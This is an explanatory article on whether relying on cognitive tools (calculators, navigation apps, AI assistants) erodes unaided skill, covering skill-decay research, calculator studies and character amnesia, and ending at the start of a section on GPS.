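# Reliance on Cognitive Tools and the Loss of Unaided Reasoning

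## What could be lost when people rely on a tool to think?

People have long used tools for mental work, such as calculators for sums, phones for directions, search engines for facts and, in recent years, AI assistants for reasoning and writing. These tools often work well. Researchers in psychology, education and medicine have asked how well people can do the same work alone after relying on them for a long time.

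Suppose a driver has followed a navigation app to every appointment for five years. Her phone dies in a town she has visited a dozen times. She knows the office is near the station, but not where the station is. She buys a paper map, turns it round twice and loses her place at the second junction. After ten minutes she parks and looks for somewhere to charge the phone. She lacks something she needs to find her way without the app, but it isn't obvious what, or whether she ever had it.

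An app that guides someone to an office is a cognitive tool, an external aid that does part of a mental task. Calculators, search engines and shopping lists are cognitive tools too. Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task requires. Dror and Harnad (2008) write in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* that people can do more when they offload some of their thinking, even though the technology has no mental states. The app user's aided performance, how well she finds the office with the app, may be excellent. The worry is about her unaided performance, how well she finds it without the app.

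### Four kinds of loss

Her trouble could be a lack of knowledge, meaning information she can recall from memory. Perhaps she never learned that the station is north of the river. It could be a lack of skill, a learned way of doing a particular kind of task, such as matching a map to the street in front of her. People acquire and keep skills through practice. Or the app might have weakened her basic cognitive abilities, which support many skills. These include attention, reasoning about unfamiliar problems and working memory (holding a few things in mind while using them). In that case she should also have more trouble splitting a restaurant bill in her head. Finally, the trouble could be her disposition to think, meaning her willingness to spend effort on reasoning. Perhaps she could have worked out the route in twenty minutes but stopped after ten.

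Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish sharply between skills and basic abilities because they expect tools to affect the two differently. Skills need practice, so a tool that takes over the practice should weaken them. Basic abilities may be less affected, since they seem to resist change in general. Cash and colleagues leave open how tools affect people's disposition to think.

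Losing a skill does limited damage, since a driver who can no longer read maps can still do arithmetic as well as before. A weaker working memory would affect all her thinking. A loss of disposition, or willingness to think, is harder to classify because it could have equally broad effects, yet might disappear as soon as someone offered her money to find her own way. It is also hard to measure, because a low score on an unaided test could mean that a person couldn't do the problems or didn't try. To distinguish the two, researchers need more than that score, such as a record of how long people persist or whether their scores recover when they are paid for correct answers.

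People have long worried about relying on tools to think, but they have not always made clear which loss they feared. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who offers a king the invention of writing as an aid to memory. The king answers that it will make learners forgetful "because they will not practice their memory", and calls it "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding". He might mean that people will carry fewer facts in their heads, or that the faculty itself will weaken. In *Is Google Making Us Stupid?*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Nicholas Carr (2008) complained that his concentration now drifted after two or three pages of a book, and cited a pathologist who said he could no longer read *War and Peace*. Carr described getting fidgety and looking for something else to do, which could be a loss of attention or a loss of patience.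 He acknowledged that anecdotes don't prove much and that the long-term experiments were still to come. He also thought Socrates was right about many of writing's effects but "shortsighted" about what else it would bring, so people can lose an ability by relying on a tool and still be better off.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Suppose the driver navigated by paper map throughout her twenties. Her trouble at the junction is then deskilling, the decline of a skill that a person already had. Her son, who has driven with a phone on the dashboard since his first lesson, would be just as lost, but his case is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work that would have built it.

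In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) applies the two terms to doctors and credits Berzin and Topol with introducing them together. They added a third term, mis-skilling, for people who learn a tool's mistakes and keep repeating them. Greengrass notes that severe deskilling and never-skilling may look identical on a single unaided test. An earlier test would distinguish them. Without one, the speed of relearning might, because people often relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material. Greengrass therefore predicts, but has not shown, that a doctor who once had a skill will recover it quickly, and that a doctor who never had it will have no such head start.

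Greengrass argues that never-skilling can happen at any age, not only to beginners. A senior physician is a novice with a disease she has never seen. If software names the disease before she has weighed the alternatives herself, she may not form the mental picture that would let her recognise the next case. It is also plausible that she would want the most help with these patients, though Greengrass says this still needs testing.

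### Effects with a tool and effects of a tool

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes effects with a tool from effects of a tool, and most of the later research depends on this distinction. Effects with a tool are changes in what people achieve while using it, whereas effects of a tool are changes that remain in the person when the tool is gone. The paper's example is an expert on the abacus, who calculates better while using it, which is an effect with the tool. She may also have absorbed its procedures so thoroughly that she now calculates better without it, which is an effect of the tool.

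A tool's effect on how well people perform with it is a poor guide to its effect on their ability without it, which can be good, bad or nil. Salomon and colleagues note that a pencil or a word processor may transform the work of remembering or writing without making its user any better at either when the tool is absent. In *Person-plus*, Perkins (1993) later named the two things a researcher might be measuring the "person-solo", who is the individual without resources, and the "person-plus", who is the individual together with the notebook, the calculator and whatever else is to hand.

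Researchers still confuse how well people perform with a tool with what they learn from using it. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) criticise a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies, here 69) of whether ChatGPT and similar tools improve student learning. It reported a large benefit, 0.7 on a standard scale, but this was for academic performance. Yan and colleagues think the figure probably reflects success at the immediate task, which would make it mostly a measure of how well students do while using the tool.

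The standard scale needs explaining. Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers convert the gap between two groups into a common unit, Cohen's d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two group averages, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. (The 0.7 above is Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as d but corrects for small samples.) *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 52 software developers learned a new programming library. On a quiz afterwards, those who had learned with an AI assistant averaged about 50%, and those who had learned without one averaged 67%, a d of 0.74. The 17-point gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 23 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average developer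 from the group without AI would have beaten about 77% of the group with it. If the scores had been less spread out, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the same gap would have given a d above 2.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels don't reflect what the skill is for, and a small effect on cancer detection matters more than a large one on a quiz.

Standard deviations can also be used to compare effects with a tool (performance while using it) and effects of it (performance afterwards without it). *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises an experiment in which access to AI raised performance during training by 1.67 standard deviations. On an unaided test straight afterwards, there was no detectable difference (−0.05 standard deviations).

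### What a study needs in order to detect a loss

To find out whether using a tool has made people lose an ability, a researcher needs to test them without the tool before they start using it and again afterward. The study also needs a comparison group, a delay before the final test, and a test of transfer, which is how practice on one task affects performance on a different one. Studies that lack one or more of these can still be informative, but only about other questions.

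In a hypothetical study, 300 adults take a mental arithmetic test without a calculator. They average 60 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 16. For the next six months, 100 of them do a daily set of sums in their heads, another 100 do the same sums on a calculator, and the rest do no sums at all. A month after the practice ends, everyone takes an equally hard test, again without a calculator.

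| Group (invented scores) | Before | After | Change | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised unaided | 60 | 72 | +12 | +0.75 |
| Used a calculator | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Did no sums | 60 | 52 | −8 | −0.50 |

The calculator users' final score was 12 points lower than that of the people who practised unaided, the same as their own earlier score, and 8 points higher than that of the people who did nothing. A journalist could therefore write that calculators hold people back, make no difference, or help people keep their skills, citing a correct comparison for each claim.

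A skill has atrophied only if the score falls below the same person's earlier score. The calculator users can still do everything they could do on the first day. They missed a gain of 12 points, which matters, perhaps seriously for a schoolchild, whose job is to improve, but their skill did not atrophy. The only people in the table whose skill did atrophy are those who did no sums, and they had no tool. Without the first test, the study would have produced only the "After" column, where the gap between 72 and 60 could easily be mistaken for lost skill. The developers' quiz can't show atrophy either, because the library was new to them and the AI group had no earlier knowledge of it to lose.

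A drop from the earlier score could have several causes, however. The second test might have been harder, or the participants more tired. People also tend to do better the second time they take a test, so an unchanged score can hide a small decline. A comparison group that takes both tests deals with these problems.

Choosing a comparison group means assuming what people would have done without the tool. Anyone who compares calculator users with people who practised unaided is assuming that the calculator users would otherwise have practised. Some would have, but those who would have avoided the sums altogether should be compared with people who did no sums, and calculator users do better than that group.

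Cash and colleagues cite a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the colon with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before an AI detection tool was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, when they worked without the tool, they found them in 22.4%. Both rates measure unaided performance, so the drop is at least the right kind of evidence for atrophy. But the two periods involved different patients, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes over the same months. Riva and colleagues therefore argue that the design does not establish that the tool caused the drop.

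Testing people right after they stop using a tool can overstate or understate how well they reason without it. They may do well because they still have the tool's answers in mind. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that participants kept some of their gains after losing the AI assistant, but it uses the words "carry over" instead of "learning" because the questions came immediately and set no new task. Riva and colleagues note that when an experimenter withdraws an assistant and tests people at once, a drop in performance may partly reflect motivation or adjustment to the changed conditions. Waiting some weeks before the test gives both distortions time to fade, but that is still short compared with the years of use that people worry about. Most of the evidence that Riva and colleagues reviewed covers minutes to weeks.

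The test of transfer helps to identify which of the four kinds of loss has occurred. If the calculator users had got worse only at sums, they would probably have lost a skill. If they had also got worse at unfamiliar puzzles without numbers, they might have lost a basic ability or the willingness to try. Measuring how long they spent on each puzzle before giving up would help the researcher distinguish between the two.

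## How does an unused skill fade, and how quickly does it return?

Greengrass expected a doctor who had lost a skill to recover it faster than a beginner could learn it. Psychologists began testing that idea more than a century ago, often on themselves, and *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes several of their experiments. Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, then practised for 11 more days and compared the two learning curves. Another investigator learned to type over five months, then tested himself after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. The first attempts after a break were usually worse than the last ones before it, but relearning took less time than the original learning.

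Psychologists call this head start savings, and measure it as a share of the original effort:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

Someone who needed 40 hours to learn to juggle and 10 hours to relearn it would have savings of 75%, no matter how badly the first throws went. Tatel points out that people who say a skill comes back like riding a bicycle are describing relearning, not retention. A minute of wobbling is acceptable on a bicycle, but someone giving CPR needs to do it well from the start because the first compressions may decide whether the patient lives.

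### Storage strength and retrieval strength

Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's "new theory of disuse" (1992) explains how someone can be unable to recall something and still relearn it quickly. According to *Forgetting as a Friend of Learning* (Bjork, 2016), the theory gives each item in memory two strengths. Storage strength is how firmly the item is connected to everything else the person knows. Retrieval strength is how easily the person can access it now, given the cues around them. Retrieval strength alone determines whether they can recall it.

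Bjork Lab's *Research* uses addresses to illustrate the difference between storage strength and retrieval strength. Your current address is high in both. The address of a friend you visited for the first time this afternoon has high retrieval strength but little storage strength, so you will probably forget it within a few days. Your childhood address may be the opposite. You learned it thoroughly, so even if you can't recall it now, you would relearn it much faster than a new one. According to the theory, disuse lowers retrieval strength but not storage strength.

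The two strengths also affect each other when a person studies or uses something again:

- The higher the storage strength, the more retrieval strength the person gains. This is why relearning is fast.
- The higher the current retrieval strength, the less storage strength the person gains. This is why repeating something already fresh in mind achieves little.

Researchers can't observe storage strength directly and infer it partly from how fast people relearn, so using it to explain fast relearning is a little circular. The rule about retrieval strength is easier to test, because it predicts that some forgetting should make the next study session more useful. Bjork and Allen tested this in 1970. People studied three words, then did either an easy or a hard task that involved repeating strings of digits aloud. Those tested straight afterwards recalled 45% of the word sets after the easy task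 and 32% after the hard one. When people instead saw the words again and took a test later, they recalled 70% after the easy task and 77% after the hard one, so the task that caused more forgetting also led to more learning.

### How much people lose, and how fast

The best-known estimate of skill loss comes from a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, who collected 189 data points from 53 articles. Each data point compares performance at the end of training with performance after a period without practice. Tatel reports that they found almost no loss within a day and a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more. A loss that large would move the average person to about the 8th percentile of performance at the end of training. Tatel also reproduces the more detailed results, which cover 178 data points and differ slightly.

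| Time without practice | Data points | Average change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Different rows pool different tasks, so together they don't show how a single skill fades. The loss is a full standard deviation in the first week and smaller by the second month, but this doesn't mean that people regain some of the skill. Some of the tasks involve memorising nonsense syllables, which people may forget unusually fast. Half of the evidence covers a week or less, and the figure for more than a year rests on three data points.

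Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on cognitive tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75), and larger losses when researchers scored accuracy (1.02) than when they scored speed (0.33). Wang's *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (2010), which covered only skills relevant to workplaces, found a much smaller overall loss of 0.38. It found no clear linear relationship between the size of the loss and the length of disuse.

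Tatel's much larger project, published as *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covers only skills with a physical component, such as typing or surgical procedures. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month of disuse, and speed by about 0.06. People had lost half of their training gains in accuracy after roughly 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after roughly 13 months.

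These averages are useful for scheduling a refresher course, but they are poor predictions for any particular skill. In Tatel's dissertation, the length of disuse explained only about 14% of the variation between accuracy results and 5% between speed results. People who had occasional chances to perform the skill during the break kept more of their accuracy, which suggests that a little practice helps a lot. That matters for tool users because they seldom give up a task completely, as when a driver with a navigation app still reads some signs.

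### Why effort protects a skill

Occasional practice helps partly because recalling something changes the memory. Bjork writes that successful recall improves later recall more than rereading does, especially when the recall is difficult. People also remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, which is called the generation effect.

In a 1978 experiment, Jacoby had people learn word pairs. Some pairs appeared whole, such as FOOT: SHOE, and others had missing letters that people had to fill in, such as FOOT: S**E. People later recalled about twice as many words they had worked out once as words they had read once. But if they read the whole pair immediately before filling in the letters, they recalled far fewer words than people who hadn't seen the answer first, because they could remember the answer instead of working it out. When 20 other pairs came between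 reading a pair and completing it, filling in the letters helped again.

Jacoby compared this to adding 37, 15 and 12, then being given the same problem again right after. People remember the answer instead of adding the numbers again. Similarly, a pupil who looks up an answer and then immediately works through the problem may be doing less work than it appears, though Jacoby tested word pairs, not homework.

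Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulty" for a condition that slows people down during practice but improves their later performance. Examples include spreading practice out, mixing different kinds of problem, and testing oneself instead of rereading. The difficulty helps only if the learner can overcome it. Someone who knew no English would gain nothing from trying to complete the word fragment S**E. So the research gives no reason to withhold help from a beginner who is completely stuck.

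People are bad at noticing which kind of practice is working because they see only their current performance, which reflects retrieval strength. Suppose a class spends an hour on one type of maths problem. By the end the answers come easily, and both teacher and pupils think the class has mastered it. Bjork Lab notes that pupils who mix several types of problem find the session harder but score better on a later test. Experience doesn't reliably correct the mistake. When people learned to recognise painters' styles, mixing the painters worked better than studying them one at a time, but participants still believed that studying one at a time was better, even after their own test results had shown it wasn't.

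### Could AI speed up the loss without people noticing?

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that AI assistants could cause both problems at once by taking away users' practice and hiding the effect on their skills. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data, and when they wrote it they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect users' skills.

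Meta-analyses support the finding that unused skills decline. Arthur and colleagues' figures also support the claim that skills requiring more thought decline faster than physical ones, but Tatel found that people generally keep complex skills better than simple ones. Reading a scan is both cognitive and complex, so the first result would suggest that a radiologist loses the skill relatively quickly, and the second that they lose it relatively slowly.

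Macnamara and colleagues argue that a person can stop using part of a skill while still doing the job. Some evidence comes from airline pilots, who after years of flying with automation were worse at keeping track of the flight but could still scan their instruments. The researchers expect AI assistants to cause a larger loss because they take over more of the thinking, such as spotting patterns and weighing outcomes, but this extension from autopilots to AI is a conjecture.

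Their claim about awareness is also untested. A surgeon who has not operated for two years knows that she is out of practice, but one who operates every week with an AI assistant sees one successful operation after another and may never ask how she would have done alone. This is plausible, given studies showing that learners judge their own progress badly. But those studies mostly concern people learning something new, and an expert with years of unaided work might be a better judge. Researchers could test this by asking experts to predict their unaided scores before measuring them.

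### Forgetting how to write characters one can still read

Many Chinese speakers who use written Chinese every day have lost part of the skill. They can't write some characters by hand, even though they know which character they want and would recognise it at once. Researchers call this character amnesia, and the Chinese expression for it means roughly "pick up the pen, forget the character".

The most common way of typing Chinese in mainland China helps to explain why people can forget how to write characters by hand. They spell a word by its sound in the Roman alphabet and choose the character from a list. Typing "yu", for example, brings up the characters for fish, language, rain and jade. The typist has to recognise the right character but never has to recall its strokes, whereas someone typing in English still spells the words.

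*Character amnesia in Chinese handwriting* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) analysed a large database of handwriting by university students. Amnesia occurred for about 42% of the characters, but only about 6% of the time. Most characters that anyone forgot were ones that most students could write. Students had more trouble with characters that were rare or that they had learned later in life. Individuals also varied widely: when 42 Mandarin speakers aged 19 to 22 each wrote 1,200 characters from dictation, one forgot a single character and another forgot 137. The hardest was 瘪 ("deflated"), which about 85% of those who knew the word couldn't write.

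The theory of disuse can explain how people remain able to read characters but forget how to write them. Retrieval strength depends on the available cues, and a reader sees the character's shape, whereas a writer has only its sound and meaning. Typing also gives people constant practice at recognizing characters. A reading test would therefore miss the loss. Similarly, someone could still be able to judge an AI assistant's answer but no longer be able to produce it, and testing only their judgment would not reveal the problem.

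It is less clear how much of the forgetting is due to typing. In Language Log's *Character amnesia yet again*, a former Harvard student remembers a professor who often forgot characters at the blackboard more than half a century ago, long before computers. The writer believes that typing has since made things much worse. That may well be right, but a 6% rate today can't show an increase without a comparable earlier rate. Some students may never have learned the rare characters properly, which would be never-skilling rather than deskilling. When 84 native speakers living in the Pacific Northwest of the United States took a dictation test, neither how often they typed nor how often they wrote by hand significantly predicted their amnesia. Their preferred typing method, their age and how long they had lived in the country did. The lack of a link with how often they typed or wrote by hand surprised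 the researcher and may reflect a weakness in the data, but it doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that people forget characters because they type instead of writing by hand.

### Is the brain like an unused muscle?

Skills and muscles both get worse without use and improve with practice, but a muscle wastes because it has too little work to do, whereas the Bjorks thought that a memory becomes harder to reach because people learn and practise other things. Matuschak, in *Loss of retrieval strength may be a function of competition*, quotes their 1992 chapter, in which they write that the loss "is not a consequence of the mere passage of time", but he adds that they gave no empirical support for this. If they were right, how much a typist's handwriting declines depends more on what she has practised instead than on how long she has gone without writing by hand.

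The comparison also makes the damage sound too general. A weak leg affects walking, climbing and standing up. Studies of skill decay show people getting worse at the things they stopped doing, but they don't show that someone who forgets how to write 瘪 has become worse at thinking. Nor do they suggest that just any mental exercise would bring the character back. That would probably take writing it from memory a few times rather than doing a daily crossword.

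## Did calculators make people worse at arithmetic?

In 1974, a basic electronic calculator cost nearly $50 (Ellington, 2000, *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*). Within a few years, almost every American home had one. Many parents and teachers feared that children would stop learning to do sums themselves. That would be closer to never-skilling (failing to acquire a skill) than to deskilling (losing one). By 1982 researchers had produced about 150 studies of calculators, but many of the early ones were weak because they were short and had few pupils.

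### Tests with a calculator and tests without one

*Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) pooled 79 reports, most of them doctoral dissertations. Each study compared pupils who used calculators in maths lessons with pupils who covered the same material without them. Some researchers let the calculator group use calculators in the final test, and others did not. Hembree analysed the aided and unaided scores separately.

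On tests without calculators, pupils of average ability who had used them in lessons did better than those who hadn't, both at routine exercises and at problem solving. Pupils of high or low ability did about the same either way. In Grade 4, however, when American children are nine or ten, sustained calculator use appeared to damage pupils' basic skills with pencil and paper.

Ellington repeated the exercise with 53 newer studies, from 1984 to 2000. The table gives some of her averages in standard deviations. A positive number means pupils who had used calculators in lessons did better, and an asterisk marks an average statistically distinguishable from zero.

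| What the test measured | Test without a calculator | Test with a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, low-ability pupils | +0.30* | +0.51* |
| Computation, mixed-ability classes | +0.08 | +0.32* |
| Retention of basic skills | −0.14 | +0.39 |

The benefits were larger when pupils could use calculators during the test. Without them, low-ability pupils who had used calculators still did better at computation than those who hadn't, and mixed-ability classes did about as well as classes that had never used them. Pupils who had used calculators were also slightly better at solving problems without them, by 0.12 standard deviations.

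Ellington concluded that calculators in lessons would not hinder pupils' skills, but some of her results are a little less reassuring. High-ability pupils who had used calculators scored 0.31 standard deviations lower at computation when tested without them, although results varied too much between studies for her to consider the average reliable. Pupils who had used graphing calculators, which can plot equations on a screen, scored 0.27 lower. That result was statistically significant, but she calculated that two more studies showing no effect would have made it non-significant.

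### Why might fourth grade be different?

One explanation is timing. American schools expected pupils to master the multiplication facts at about this age, and *The Effectiveness of Using a Hand-Held Calculator as an Instructional Aid* (Dean, 1980) reports an experiment on fourth-graders learning them. A child who reads 7 × 8 = 56 off a screen while still learning these facts may miss the practice that would have fixed it in memory, whereas a twelve-year-old has probably known the answer for years.

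An experiment by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz, described in Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK*, supports this explanation. Third-graders spent one class period on multiplication problems. Some worked out each answer themselves, and others read it from a calculator. On a later test, children who had known few multiplication facts at the start did worse if they had read the answers, while those who already knew some did equally well either way. This resembles Jacoby's finding that people remember words better when they work them out, except that here the benefit depended on what the learner already knew.

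Both groups of children had calculators. One group worked out the answers and then checked them on a calculator, while the other got the answers from the calculator first. The experiment therefore gives teachers no reason to ban calculators from the classroom. The children who used the calculator first completed more problems and made fewer errors during the lesson, so the lesson probably seemed to be going well. But the experiment covered only one lesson, and some other experiments comparing mental practice with calculator practice have found no advantage for working out the answers.

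Timing can't fully explain the Grade 4 result, however. Third-graders know even fewer multiplication facts, yet Hembree, whose studies covered Grades 3 to 9 best, found no such harm in Grade 3. The Grade 4 result may also be due to chance, since one grade can stand out by chance when many are analysed separately. Ellington later found no significant effect on basic skills in mixed-ability classes from kindergarten to Grade 5, but she pooled those grades, which could hide a problem in one of them.

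### What the classroom studies leave out

Most of these researchers added calculators to ordinary maths teaching, so the pupils still had lessons on written methods and practised them. Critics worry more about children who use a calculator instead of practising, and the studies' averages are much weaker evidence about those children.

The trials were also short compared with a childhood. In *Effectiveness of using hand-held calculators for learning decimal quantities*, for example, 175 sixth-graders had 25 days of lessons. Ellington found only four results on whether pupils retained basic skills when tested without a calculator. All four were slightly negative, but together they were too imprecise to distinguish a small loss from no loss. Both meta-analyses cover research from before most children carried a calculator in their phone.

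*Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?*, by Foxman and Duffin, adds that researchers could work only in schools that agreed to take part, and that these schools received guidance that others didn't. It also describes a bolder English project, the Calculator Aware Number Curriculum, which began in 1986. Pupils had calculators from the age of six, and their teachers did not teach the standard written methods. Many of these children met decimals and negative numbers earlier than usual, and their mental arithmetic developed alongside their calculator use. The project had no built-in comparison group, and Duffin, the paper's co-author, was its evaluator. A similar Australian project did have comparison groups and produced similar results. But teachers in both countries also adopted a more open-ended style of teaching, so it is hard to credit the calculator alone.

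### Do countries with fewer calculators do better?

Comparing countries avoids the problem of short trials, because pupils are taught under a national policy for years. Foxman and Duffin discuss a 1991 comparison of 13-year-olds in 20 countries and conclude that there was little or no correlation between calculator use and overall performance. Switzerland and Korea, which introduced calculators late, did well, while England and the United States, which allowed them early, had low scores in number work. But France and the Soviet Union also scored well without banning calculators.

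National policy is also a poor measure of how much children use calculators. Surveys found that many primary teachers in England allowed calculators in principle but were reluctant to use them in class. England's number scores were already low in 1981, before calculators were common in its schools. They fell further between 1982 and 1987, as calculators spread, but pupils with more experience of calculators tended to score higher. Foxman and Duffin suspect that richer families were more likely to own a calculator. If so, neither trend is strong evidence about the calculator's effect.

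The best-known comparison of adults is *Cognitive Arithmetic Across Cultures* (2001), by Jamie Campbell and Qilin Xue. They tested university students who had gone to school in China, Canadian students of Chinese origin, and other Canadian students. The students educated in China did best at arithmetic with several steps. On simple problems such as 3 × 4, they and the Canadians of Chinese origin did equally well, and both groups did better than the other Canadians.

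The University of Saskatchewan's *Mindful of math*, which describes Campbell's research, suggests that calculators could be part of the reason, since Canadian pupils start using them early and Chinese students often have no access to them until university. It also mentions language, teaching methods and parents' expectations. The Canadians of Chinese origin had gone to Canadian schools, presumably with the same calculators as their classmates, but were as quick and accurate at simple sums as students from China. This suggests that something outside school probably mattered more for simple sums. Calculators might have contributed to the gap in complex arithmetic, but so might many other differences between Chinese and Canadian schools.

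Comparisons between generations are also ambiguous. Researchers found no gap in arithmetic between Chinese and American adults aged 60 to 80 with similar general intelligence, but Chinese pupils in Grades 6 and 12 were ahead of American ones. American arithmetic could have declined after calculators arrived, but a change in how American schools taught arithmetic would fit the results equally well. The researchers also thought that Chinese arithmetic had improved over the same period, which American calculators can't explain.

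### Would people notice a wrong answer?

People with little feel for numbers may be worse off even with a calculator, because they can't tell when its answer is wrong. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave undergraduates an on-screen calculator programmed to show wrong answers to certain problems. Students counted as suspicious if they re-entered the calculation or wrote down the correct answer instead of the one shown.

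In the first experiment the calculator added 15% to two answers. One problem asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994, and the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. (Half the students saw only the subtraction.) Of the 94 students who used the calculator for this problem, 20 (21%) showed suspicion. The other problem gave the total tuition bill and asked for the price of one credit hour, and 8 of 109 users (7%) showed suspicion. When the researchers invited comments at the end, 4 of the 120 students with a rigged calculator said they had doubted it.

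The researchers then made the errors much larger by having the calculator add 120%. This made the grandmother 114, and 53 of 87 users (61%) showed suspicion, but only 16 of 110 (15%) did so for the credit hour. When the calculator gave 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45, about a quarter of users questioned it, although half of 0.9 can't be more than three. Students were more likely to notice the inflated answers when the problem described a real situation, because the context could make a number look odd, as it did with the grandmother's age.

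The students were taking part for course credit and may not have cared, so in a third experiment LaCour and colleagues offered the best performers a chance to win a $5 gift card. Scores on a separate test of number skills were 0.48 standard deviations higher than in the earlier experiments, but students were no more suspicious of the calculator. This counts somewhat against a loss of disposition, or willingness to think, although a chance of winning $5 is a weak incentive.

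In all three experiments, students with better number skills were more likely to catch the errors, though they used the calculator about as often as everyone else. Unaided skill therefore seems to help people perform better with a calculator. The experiments don't show that calculators had made the other students less able to spot errors, because they included no group that had grown up without calculators. LaCour and colleagues doubt that anyone could now run a controlled experiment on that question, since calculators are so widespread.

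### The school dispute

The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, quotes a 2005 Thomas B. Fordham Foundation report on American state maths standards that criticised the use of calculators in schools. The foundation accepted them in a high-school science class, where arithmetic is a means to an end. In primary school, it argued, the point is to think about numbers, and a calculator lets children "arrive at answers without thinking". It also complained that older pupils who plot straight lines on a graphing calculator may never notice that two points are enough to fix a line.

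The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* makes the opposing case, drawing on a review of research on teaching maths to children aged 9 to 14. The foundation found strong evidence that calculators can improve both calculation and problem solving if pupils also learn mental methods. It recommends that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day. Before multiplying 4271.3 by 289.6 on a calculator, for example, a pupil should work out that the answer is roughly 4,000 × 300, or 1.2 million. If the screen then shows about 123,000, the pupil will know that they mistyped something, a check that many of LaCour's undergraduates evidently didn't make.

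These positions conflict less than they appear to. The Fordham Foundation objected to calculators replacing practice, while the Education Endowment Foundation defends using them alongside it. In 2008 the National Mathematics Advisory Panel, which advised the American government, warned that fluency would suffer "to the degree that calculators impede the development of automaticity". The meta-analyses suggest that calculators mostly didn't harm fluency in ordinary lessons. They can't rule out harm to a child who uses a calculator before trying the problem unaided, and the experiment with third-graders suggests that such a child does lose something if they don't yet know their multiplication facts. So whether children learn these facts before using calculators matters more than whether their school owns calculators.

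### Could relying on a calculator weaken reasoning in general?

Hardly any of these studies tested whether calculator use affected skills beyond those being taught. Ellington looked for effects on pupils' work in other areas of maths, but found no usable results from tests taken without a calculator. Reasoning outside maths is even further from what the studies measured. If calculators had damaged pupils' working memory or their ability to solve unfamiliar problems, these studies could easily have missed it. The small improvement in problem solving is not good evidence of a general benefit either, since the problems came from maths lessons.

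A calculator also takes over only a small part of the thinking. Henry Kepner, then president of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, told the Hechinger Report that pupils use it after deciding what to do with the numbers. They can get that decision wrong even when the calculator works perfectly. In LaCour's second experiment, only 7 of 120 students correctly simplified −5.25². Most squared 5.25 and then gave a positive answer, because they wrongly believed the two minus signs would cancel.

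Nursing students have a similar difficulty when they work out drug doses. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a research review, describes three comparisons of students with and without calculators. In one, students with calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones, such as setting up the wrong calculation, which gives the wrong dose even if the arithmetic is correct. In another, calculators didn't help with conceptual problems, and the third found no significant differences.

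People who rely on a calculator still have to decide which calculation to do, so they keep practising that part of the reasoning. A pupil who gives the whole problem to an AI assistant may not practise it, so decades of mostly reassuring calculator studies are weak evidence that AI is harmless in maths classes.

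## Does satellite navigation weaken the sense of direction?

A driver following spoken directions doesn't have to decide anything about the route, so a navigation app takes over more of the task than a calculator does. Navigation also depends partly on a brain system that supports other kinds of memory. For both reasons, navigation is a good case for testing whether relying on a tool can damage more than a single skill.

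### Two ways of finding a route

People can find their way without a device by learning where landmarks lie in relation to one another, which gives them a mental map. Someone who knows that the station is north of the river and the office is east of the station can work out a route she has never taken, or get round a closed road. People can also learn a series of turns, such as left at the church and right at the garage. Following a learned series takes little thought and works well for a daily commute, but it fails if they start from somewhere else.

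*Navigating space and the developing mind*, a review of the research, links mental maps to the hippocampus, a brain structure that also supports memory for events. It links movements that people plan relative to their own position, such as turns, to the caudate nucleus, which is also involved in habits. Experiments, many of them on rats, have found that damage to one system impairs one kind of route learning but not the other.

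Following an instruction such as "Turn right in 500 metres" resembles making a learned turn, such as turning left at a church. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, therefore expected people who often used GPS (satellite navigation) to rely more on learned turns and less on mental maps. But a driver following spoken directions doesn't have to notice the church. Turn-by-turn guidance mainly replaces the mental map, but it may also take away some practice at learning turns.

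### Learning less about one route

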